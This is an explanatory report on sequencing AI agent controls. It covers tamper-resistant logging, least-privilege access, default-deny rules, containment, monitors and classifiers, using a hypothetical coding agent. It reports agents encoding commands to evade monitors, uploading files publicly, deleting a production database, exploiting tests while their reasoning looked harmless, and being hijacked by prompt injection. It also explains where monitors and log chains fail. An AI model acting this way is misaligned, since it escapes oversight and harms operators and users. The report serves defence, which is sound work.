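# Which AI controls should come first: logging, access restriction and incident reporting before advanced oversight tools

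## What are baseline controls, and what are advanced oversight tools?

AI controls are the measures an organisation takes to keep the AI systems it builds or uses from causing harm. Some come from ordinary computer security, such as keeping a record of what happens, limiting who can reach what, and reporting what goes wrong. Others are newer and exist only because of AI, such as testing whether a model could break into a power company, or using a second model to monitor the first for misconduct. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how their research centre at Georgetown University found more than 7,700 recommendations in 52 guidance documents on AI, and condensed them to 258. Few organisations have the staff to do all of this at once, so they have to decide what comes first. Putting controls in place in a set order, with a later stage waiting on an earlier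 one, is called staged sequencing.

The question is most pressing for agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps, for example by running code or sending requests. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from the cyber-security agencies of five countries, points out that some agents can also start other agents to do parts of the job.

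Suppose a company that sells booking software to hotels runs a coding agent. An engineer types a request, such as fixing a failing login test, and the agent reads the company's code, edits files, runs commands and submits the change. To do this, it holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. The engineers want it to work overnight without asking permission, and someone proposes an AI monitor to watch it. The company can spare one security engineer, who could start with the monitor or first find out what the agent can access and whether anyone keeps a record of what it does.

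### The baseline controls

A baseline control is a well-understood safeguard that does not depend on understanding the model. The baseline controls that matter most for the company's choice are logging, access restriction and incident reporting.

Logging means that the software around the agent records each action, with its time and result, in a place the agent cannot alter. For the coding agent, that would cover commands, file edits, network requests and every use of a credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to give agents no write access to logs. In one of their scenarios, an agent with broad permissions receives a request to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent's own summary of its work cannot replace the log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*,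 the co-founder of a security firm advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to look for evidence elsewhere.

Access restriction sets what the agent can reach. The governing rule is least privilege, which the glossary entry *least privilege* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines as restricting users, and programs acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks need. A default-deny setting applies this rule by blocking every action or connection that nobody has expressly allowed. A sandbox goes further by running the agent in an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The hotel-software company might let its agent change one code repository and contact a dozen approved addresses, but give it no key to the customer database. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*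 describes a May 2026 case in which an agent's access was too broad. The agent, at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the whole production database along with its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

Incident reporting procedures set out who tells whom about what, and how fast. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses the term narrowly, to mean a formal notice to a designated authority, and distinguishes it from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. But a report to an authority has to start inside the company, with an engineer who notices something odd and knows whom to call. Ben Beath, chief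 AI officer at the consultancy Avanade, doesn't let an agent go live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He told IT Brew, for *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, that there is often no real answer to the question of who that person is.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published definitions of incidents and near-misses, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. A control incident is an event in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Instructions from an attacker count as being told to, so if the coding agent leaks a file because of a prompt injection (orders planted in a web page or document that the agent will read), the company has suffered a security breach but not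 a control incident. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes what would qualify as a near-miss. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. No attacker had suggested this, and an automated check stopped the attempt.

### The advanced tools

An advanced oversight tool is a method that judges what a model can do, intends or is doing.

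In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks that simulate a harmful act, such as breaking into a simulated network, and count how often it succeeds. A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend techniques that elicit the model's full capabilities, such as taking the best of many attempts at the same task. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

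A monitor is a model or set of rules that checks an agent's actions, network traffic or reasoning text (the working that many models write out before they act) and flags or blocks anything that isn't allowed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a monitor limited to actions can check only the commands, edits, test results and finished product, while one that also reads the reasoning may find evidence that the agent intended to cheat. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reads both. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by one of the company's researchers, it has caught agents encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. The more serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months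 and tens of millions of agent runs, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. OpenAI's monitor checks actions after they happen, while a monitor in Anthropic's coding product decides whether to allow an action before it happens.

Two easily confused numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Coverage is the share of an organisation's AI activity that reaches a log or monitor. Recall is the share of harmful events within that activity that the monitor flags. OpenAI's post reports coverage of 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 83% recall on a small set of dangerous actions from real sessions. A monitor with excellent coverage can still miss most harmful events, and a monitor that catches nearly all the harmful events it receives may cover only one team.

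An interpretability probe looks inside the model. Researchers record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, on examples with and without some property such as deception, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. They then run the classifier on new activity. (Anthropic also uses the word "probe" for a filter that scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions, which is a different job.)

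In an independent audit, outside examiners check an organisation's safety claims against its records, its systems and sometimes the model itself. The October practices would have auditors assess an operator's arrangements for control, monitoring and incident detection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current US administration's term for AI). An audit can therefore cover the baseline controls too. It belongs with the advanced tools because judging the model itself requires expertise and, usually, the results of evaluations and monitoring.

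### Hard cases at the boundary

A workable test is to count a safeguard as a baseline control if it would work the same way without any knowledge of the model behind the agent.

Some monitors are baseline controls, while others are closer to advanced tools. A network alarm that goes off whenever the agent's machine contacts an address missing from an approved list is a monitor by the definition above, and it runs automatically. It is still a baseline control, because it only compares an address with a list. If the company replaces the list with software that learns the agent's usual traffic and flags departures from it, the alarm depends on an estimate of how the model normally behaves, which makes it closer to an advanced tool.

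A sandbox easily qualifies as a baseline control. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that a company can build one from network segmentation and firewall rules, which security teams have used for decades. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Evaluators also run their riskiest tests inside sandboxes, so an advanced tool may depend on a baseline control to run safely.

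Human code review is harder to classify. It counts as a baseline control because the reviewer judges the code without needing a theory of the model that wrote it, and software companies reviewed code this way long before AI wrote any. But its quality depends on the reviewer's attention, which fades. The best numbers come from a related check, the prompt that asks a user to approve an agent's next command. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these prompts. It then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more careless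 than an engineer on a live system. People also look harder at some things, and users reject 39% of the plans an agent puts to them. Even so, the classifier, which is an advanced tool, did much better than the human testers.

The classifier in that study is the hardest case because it restricts access by judgement. Anthropic's product, auto mode, sorts an agent's actions before any reach the classifier. It automatically allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later, and a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed action to decide whether the user authorised it. The fixed list and the folder rule are baseline controls, while the classifier is an advanced tool that can misjudge an action. In Anthropic's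 tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones, or about nine. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked to clean up a proposed change, the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

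Withholding a credential from an agent avoids this kind of misreading. When Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it still recommended running agents in isolated environments. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, its customer Gusto applies the baseline control first, routing its agents' traffic to outside tools through a proxy so that the agents have tightly scoped permissions before the classifier is applied.

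### What "baseline" means

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes sandboxes, least-privilege access and similar measures as established and deterministic (the same input always produces the same result). They are also cheap at first, because most companies already have firewalls, user accounts and log storage.

Baseline controls are most useful because they work regardless of the model's motives. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. If the hotel-software company's agent has no key to the customer database, the database is safe from it in all four cases, and nobody has to work out which one applies. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can't guarantee this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes agents that were trained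 heavily against such a monitor and kept exploiting the tests, while their written reasoning came to look harmless.

A firewall works the same way whatever the agent's goal, but a skilled agent may find a port that somebody left open. Under the October practices, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, as The National Law Review notes. Several of the incidents AI developers disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026 began with a gap in containment.

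Calling baseline controls "well understood" needs some qualification when they are applied to AI agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that agents produce very long logs, with much repetitive or loosely structured content, and that NIST is looking at how its log-management guidance should change for AI. Ordinary controls may also miss some problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop listed prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions among them. The hotel company's log might show that the agent sent a file to an approved address with a valid key, but not that it was the wrong file. An AI monitor might notice the mistake, which is a good reason for the company to want one.

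### Three claims inside "basics first"

People who say the basics should come first may mean that the company should build them first, fund them first or rely on them first, and each would require the company to do something different.

In its strict form, staged sequencing is about the order in which controls are built, so a security engineer does not start on the monitor until the logs, access limits and reporting procedure are running. Published baselines do not always require this order. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes baseline controls as what every system must have, but its table of safeguards lists logging, access control, incident response and evaluation together in every phase from design to operation.

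If the claim is about funding, work on both can proceed at the same time, but the basics get money and staff first when either is short. The company might run a free trial of the monitor while its engineer spends most of the week on permissions.

Reliance means basing a decision, such as a release or wider permissions, on what a tool reports. Under this version, the company may install the monitor tomorrow and spend most of its budget on it. But it may not give the agent overnight access to live servers because the monitor has raised no alerts for a month if nobody has checked that the monitor covers all of the agent's work, that the logs are intact and that an alert reaches a person. Some official advice already takes this approach. Under the October practices, operators should confirm that monitors, logging, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all function before they restart agents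 after an incident, as The Vanguard USA reports. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises Australia's advice, which is to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

The reliance claim requires the least of these. A company that finishes its basics before it builds anything else will satisfy it automatically, and a company that builds everything at once can satisfy it too. It is also the easiest to defend, because no one has to go without a monitor. The hotel-software company can use the monitor's alerts from the first day, as long as it does not yet treat a lack of alerts as proof that the agent is safe.

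## What should be logged, and how can the logs be trusted?

The hotel-software company can tell whether a month without alerts was safe only if it has a log that comes from neither the agent nor the monitor. The log must contain enough detail for someone who wasn't there to work out what happened and why. The company also needs good reason to believe that nobody has changed the log since it was written.

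### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and identify which records would reveal each. System factors are weaknesses introduced by the developer, such as bad training data or faulty scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors arise from the situation, such as a vague request, a tool with more privileges than the task needs, or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an error message. The user's request and the outside material that the agent read help to identify contextual causes, while the scaffolding's logs help to identify system causes. The model's reasoning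 text and actions are relevant to all three groups, so they are probably the most important records to keep.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public notices describe the attack but don't establish whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a real request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A developer would probably repair those two faults differently, and would need logs of what the model read and wrote to tell which one occurred.

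*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 23 experts on what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. Much of their list separates what the agent could have done from what it did, such as the tools it had available from those it used, and the autonomy its designers intended from the autonomy it had at the time. The experts also want a record of every read and write to the agent's memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there, and of the chain of delegation, which shows whether the agent was acting under an engineer's account or its own. Some of this information exists only while the agent is running and is lost unless the company records it then.

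An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that each agent have a named owner and that the log show the permissions in force when the agent acted, which may differ from those it had at launch. It also recommends that separate software decide whether to allow each action and record the decision, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own explanation.

### One action as a log entry

Suppose that at 02:14 the hotel company's agent, still working on the failing login test, installs a small software package. The next morning an engineer learns that the package steals passwords. A good log entry for the installation might look like this:

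| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | 02:14:07 UTC, entry 4,812 | Where the action falls in the sequence |
| Agent and owner | Coding agent 3; head of the platform team | Whom to call |
| Identity used | The agent's own account, at an engineer's request | Whose permissions applied |
| Versions | Exact model and scaffolding versions | Whether a recent update changed the behaviour |
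| Instructions | "Fix the failing login test", plus the standing instructions | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Inputs | The test's error message; full text of a forum page | What influenced the agent |
| Reasoning text | The forum page recommends this package for the error | Why the agent may have acted |
| Tool call | Command to install version 2.3 of the package; succeeded | What the agent did |
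| Permission decision | Allowed under rule 14, which approves the package registry | Why nothing stopped it |
| Network traffic | 1.2 MB received from the registry, as seen by the proxy | Whether outside evidence agrees |
| Human approval | None required for installations | Whether a person had a chance to object |

The investigator would probably read the saved forum page first. If it contains hidden text aimed at AI agents, this was a prompt injection, and the company has to deal with an attacker. If someone recommended the package without knowing it was malicious, the agent made a mistake that a tired engineer might also have made. Either way, the permission decision shows that the agent broke no rule. Rule 14 approved every package in the registry, and the company can fix that by the afternoon.

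Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its action, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check against the other logged fields.

Detailed logs can also be useless if they record the wrong details. When an agent operates a web browser, a log may record only that the agent clicked on a certain region of the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that an investigator needs to know that the region held the "approve" button.

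### Protecting the log from changes

An entry like this is of little use if the agent, or someone who has hijacked it, can edit the entry afterwards. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, and the October practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs.

To protect the log, the company stores it on a separate server for which the agent has no credentials. The scaffolding and the network proxy send each entry there immediately, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. An agent with full control of its own machine could still stop the scaffolding from sending anything, so at least one source of entries should run on a machine that the agent can't tamper with. The proxy meets this requirement for network traffic.

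When several machines write to one log, their clocks have to agree. If the proxy's clock runs forty seconds slow, the download in the example appears to begin before the agent issued the command, and an investigator might conclude that something else on the machine caused it. The usual remedy is to set every machine's clock from the same time source and have the log server add its own timestamp when each entry arrives. It also helps if each machine numbers its entries, because a gap in the numbers then shows that an entry never arrived.

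A hash chain makes later changes visible. It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole book. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, a one-letter change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. For each new entry e(i), the log server computes:

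h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The server joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry and takes the fingerprint of the result. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the server uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Because h(1) goes into h(2), and h(2) into h(3), each fingerprint depends on every entry before it.

Suppose a log has five entries and an intruder alters entry 3 to hide the installation. An auditor who recomputes h(3) from the altered entry gets a value that differs from the stored one. The intruder can overwrite the stored h(3) as well, but the server calculated h(4) from the old h(3), so the mismatch moves to entry 4. To remove it, the intruder must recompute h(3), h(4) and h(5). Deleting entry 3 also creates a mismatch at entry 4, because h(4) depends on the deleted h(3).

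But anyone can recompute the chain in a fraction of a second, because the formula contains no secret. An intruder who can write to the whole log can therefore produce a false version in which every fingerprint checks out. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the intruder can't reach it, for example with an auditor or a second cloud provider. The false log's h(5) won't match the copy. The copy also lets the company detect an intruder who deletes the last two entries, which would leave a shorter chain with no mismatch inside it.

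If the company makes these copies hourly, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught. If the 01:00 copy matches the log and the 02:00 copy does not, the earliest changed entry was logged between those times. The chain can't restore the original text, so the company also needs a backup. In a press release for its own logging framework, the VeritasChain Standards Organization describes SHA-256 chains with digital signatures, which tie each entry to its issuer. The framework also deposits fingerprints in outside logs that accept only additions.

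The chain cannot reveal an event that never reached the log. If the agent finds a network route around the proxy, no record of it reaches the log server, the next entry links to the previous one, and all the fingerprints still match. A 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs, for example, could cover only the runs that had left a record. Pustozerova and colleagues regard the completeness of incident reports as an open research question. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written.

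The company can find some of the gaps in its logs by comparing records from independent sources. For example, if the code repository's history contains a change at 03:20 that is missing from the agent's log, the company knows that the log is incomplete. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an agent's operator and the providers of its tools could both keep logs, since the operator's logs may better show how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's may show more about the tool's own effects.

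### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and hiring, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

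Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A company that rents its model from a vendor may control the proxy's records while the vendor holds the reasoning text, so their contract should specify who keeps which records.

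None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Older guides, such as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, still give the original date. Systems already in use by the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

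Whether the duties cover an agent's tool calls depends on what the agent is for. The hotel company's coding agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would not apply to it. If the company used an agent to rank job applicants, the rules would normally apply, and a tool call that could create a risk would seem to fall within Article 12's general wording. But the articles specify no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, so companies will have to decide how much detail to record.

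Technical standards may eventually help. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final-draft stage, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The international standard supplies the technical groundwork and the European one connects it to the Act, so a company that follows the finished European standard can presume that it complies. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. It groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12, and tool calls do not appear in any of its headings.

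Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises an agent in small steps, so that nobody recognises the attack until the early logs are gone. Shorter periods are riskier. Infosecurity Magazine describes a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Anyone who kept logs for only 30 days would already have deleted the records of that access. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, for example by making purchases from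 a user's account.

### Privacy, theft, cost and unread logs

More complete logs contain more personal information. The hotel company's agent might open a test data file that contains real guests' names and copy them into the log. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the full log but include only a redacted version in an incident report, with the rest available to investigators on request. They also suggest replacing users' names with anonymous identifiers. This reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, and Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to examine in depth how extensive logging fits with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. The hotel company's best remedy is to deny the agent access to guests' names so that they never enter the log.

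Removing a log entry to erase personal data breaks the hash chain. A company can avoid this with crypto-shredding, which means encrypting personal details with a separate key before they enter the log and later destroying the key. The details become unreadable and the chain stays intact. VeritasChain calls this compatible with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but it has a product to promote, so a company should take its own legal advice.

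A log that gathers source code, customer data and passwords in one place is also a target for thieves. It should record which password or key the agent used, but never the password or key itself. Software can strip out most secrets before they are stored, but it will miss some, so the company should also encrypt the log, let very few people read it and record who does. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that where the law requires incident reports, someone might attack a company purely to force confidential details into the report. This is another reason to decide separately what to store and what to disclose.

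Storage costs depend heavily on whether the logs store the same text repeatedly. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the model rereads about 400 kilobytes of text at each one. Logging all of that text every time takes 80 megabytes per run, while logging only what is new takes about 0.4. For fifty runs a night over six months, the totals are roughly 720 gigabytes and 4 gigabytes. Most companies could afford either, but a developer with millions of runs might not. Pustozerova and colleagues would also accept a version number instead of a full copy when outside data is versioned and the agent can't alter it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an agent that summarises public documents needs less logging than one that can move money. For a company with one security engineer, staff time is likely to cost more than storage.

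Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody will read the logs. An unread log can still help an investigator afterwards, but it won't stop an incident in progress. When an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test began sending data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, the institute's monitoring detected it and the team contained the incident within an hour. Someone at the hotel company should be responsible for reading the log and have the authority to stop the agent. IAPP similarly argues that an organisation chart is little evidence of human oversight under the AI Act without a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalation. A few simple alerts, such as one for any connection to an unlisted address, would spare the reviewer from reading thousands of routine entries.

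Infosecurity Magazine also suggests a simple test. A company picks one agent and one important thing it did last week, then uses only existing records to try to identify the agent and establish what it could do, why the action was allowed, what influenced it and how events unfolded. If the hotel company tried this on the package installation, it might find a complete record of the command but no copy of the forum page.

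## What should AI agents and people be allowed to reach?

The hotel company's agent broke no rule when it installed the package that steals passwords, and even with a perfect log, the company would have learned of the theft only afterwards. Access restriction limits the damage in advance by limiting which credentials are on the agent's machine. If the machine held an engineer's full account, the thief could read every hotel's bookings, but if it held only a key to one code repository, the thief could read just some source code.

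### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an access control

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, such as "Do not open the customer database." The model processes this sentence along with the other text it receives, including error messages and forum pages, and then proposes an action. Nothing between the agent and the database enforces the instruction. If the agent misinterprets it, or follows a planted instruction instead, the database will still accept the agent's key.

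Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance in September 2026 for companies that already run agents. They warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend applying the user's permissions when the software looks up data and filtering the results before they reach the model. An attacker may still trick the agent into revealing all the data it has, but that data won't include records the user isn't allowed to see.

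Clear prompts are still worth writing because they probably make misuse rarer, but they don't limit the damage when misuse happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners who test its models to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope. Prompts should give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than describe the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since the description may turn out to be false.

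### Identities, permissions and expiry dates

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use the account of the engineer who runs it. The agent then inherits every permission the engineer has collected over the years, and its actions are hard to distinguish from the engineer's in the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The operator keeps a register of approved agents, refuses any agent or key not on it, and regularly compares the register with the agents actually running.

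An agent with its own identity can still have too much access. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into acting for someone with less authority.

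The remedy is to apply least privilege in more detail than a list of systems allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, which the hotel company could apply to its coding agent like this:

| Level | What the company decides | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | File editor, test runner and package installer, but no email |
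| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | Installer available only if a test reports a missing package |
| Arguments | Which files, recipients or amounts a call may name | Edits only in one repository, on a draft copy of the code |
| Data | How much of a result goes back to the model | Test records with guests' names removed |
| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | A helper that reads error messages can't edit files |

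The company shouldn't expect the agent to choose the less privileged tool by itself. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often pick a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of task-by-task permissions to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for permissions by job role for their staff because they could not reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, and the evaluation found this feasible.

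The weak point is the step that turns a task into permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task description can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. If a model chooses the permissions, the restriction depends on the model's judgement and is no longer a baseline control. A small company could avoid this by setting the permissions for each type of task in advance, so that "fix a test" always grants the same few.

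Permissions also tend to grow. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, gives three reasons: an agent picks up the access of each system it connects to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but his main example is well documented. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens already gave access to the records, so the attackers didn't have to break through the organisations' own defences.

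Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends, and issuing keys for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. AWS's *Agentic security* gives similar advice. If the malicious package steals a key that expires in sixteen minutes, the thief can use it only for that long. A key valid for 90 days could keep working until somebody notices the theft. An automated attack can finish within sixteen minutes, though, so short expiry times can't replace narrow permissions.

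### Checks on tool calls and outbound traffic

Permissions need enforcement, which a policy engine can provide. This separate program sits between the agent and its tools, checks every proposed call against written rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default-deny approach to tool calls the most critical design pattern for securing agents, Help Net Security reports. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, describes a working version in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. In his version, the agent never receives unrestricted credentials. A query that only reads data may run automatically, a change may need approval, and the engine can block destructive actions entirely. His team tests the engine with disguised commands and with multi-step routes to the same forbidden result.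 A test passes only if nothing changes in outside systems and the blocked attempt leaves a complete record.

A policy engine can block only what passes through it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, explains that the point of enforcement determines which operations a system can detect and which effects it can prevent. An engine that checks each call separately might allow an agent to read a confidential file and, ten minutes later, upload text from it to a website. Some newer designs keep a history of calls to check the order of events and where a value came from. But if the agent puts both steps into one script, even these designs may receive only the call "run this script".

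A default-deny rule on outbound traffic can stop the upload even if the policy engine missed it. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the October practices, operators should limit an agent's network access to a strict list of approved addresses and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. The hotel company already has such a list, and the malicious package came from an address on it. Many people can publish to a public package registry, so approving the registry means approving all of them. A private copy of only reviewed packages would close this gap, but somebody would have to review them.

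The SANS and AWS guidance also lists three capabilities that no single agent should combine: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it away. The coding agent reads forum pages and has some outside connections, so it should never see guests' records. A second agent that answers hotels' questions about their bookings needs the records and should therefore have no access to the open web.

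Default-deny also takes effect sooner than anomaly detection, because a rule that blocks unlisted actions works on the first day. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before they tune rules for detecting anomalies. They advise starting with the riskiest agents, which keep running while the data is collected. AWS sells security products, and the SANS Institute lists the related AWS conference session as sponsored by AWS, so some caution about the guidance is reasonable. But this advice favours a plain rule over the behavioural detection that AWS also sells.

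### Sandboxes and model weights

A sandbox covers gaps in the rules, because an agent that finds an unguarded command can use it only inside the sandbox. Anthropic asks partners who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. Partners should check this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

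The October practices add single-use infrastructure where possible, which means the company runs each task on a fresh machine and then discards it, so nothing an agent or attacker planted there survives into the next run. Capable models have found flaws in sandbox isolation, so a sandbox makes escape less likely but doesn't rule it out.

For companies that build models, the most sensitive asset is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards or logs, and the developer can't switch that copy off. The National Law Review notes that the October practices identify two particular concerns, copying weights and running a model without monitoring.

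Limits on access to model weights have to cover staff as well as agents, since an attacker can steal an employee's account as easily as an agent's key. The main measure is to reduce standing access, meaning accounts that can open a system at any time. Staff can instead request access for a stated purpose and lose it when the work is done. The hotel company rents its model, so it holds no weights, but it has administrator accounts that can change what the agent may do. Under the agencies' guidance, agents must not be able to change their own privileges, and few people at the company should be able to change those privileges.

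### Revoking access and stopping a run

Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told a Washington conference in October 2026 that staff responsible for an agent need a "kill switch", MeriTalk (2026) reports. But participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop all of an agent's activity, because the agent can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. For example, the coding agent might already have started a job on a cloud server under its own key, and turning off the agent's machine might not stop that job.

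The SANS and AWS guidance therefore recommends containment on four layers at once:

- revoke the agent's credentials and end its open sessions
- block outbound traffic
- disable its tools and freeze its state
- restrict its access to data and increase logging

The hotel company could put all four into one script that the person on call can run at night. Freezing the agent also preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy. Separate identities help here, because revoking a shared account would lock out the engineer who is trying to fix the problem.

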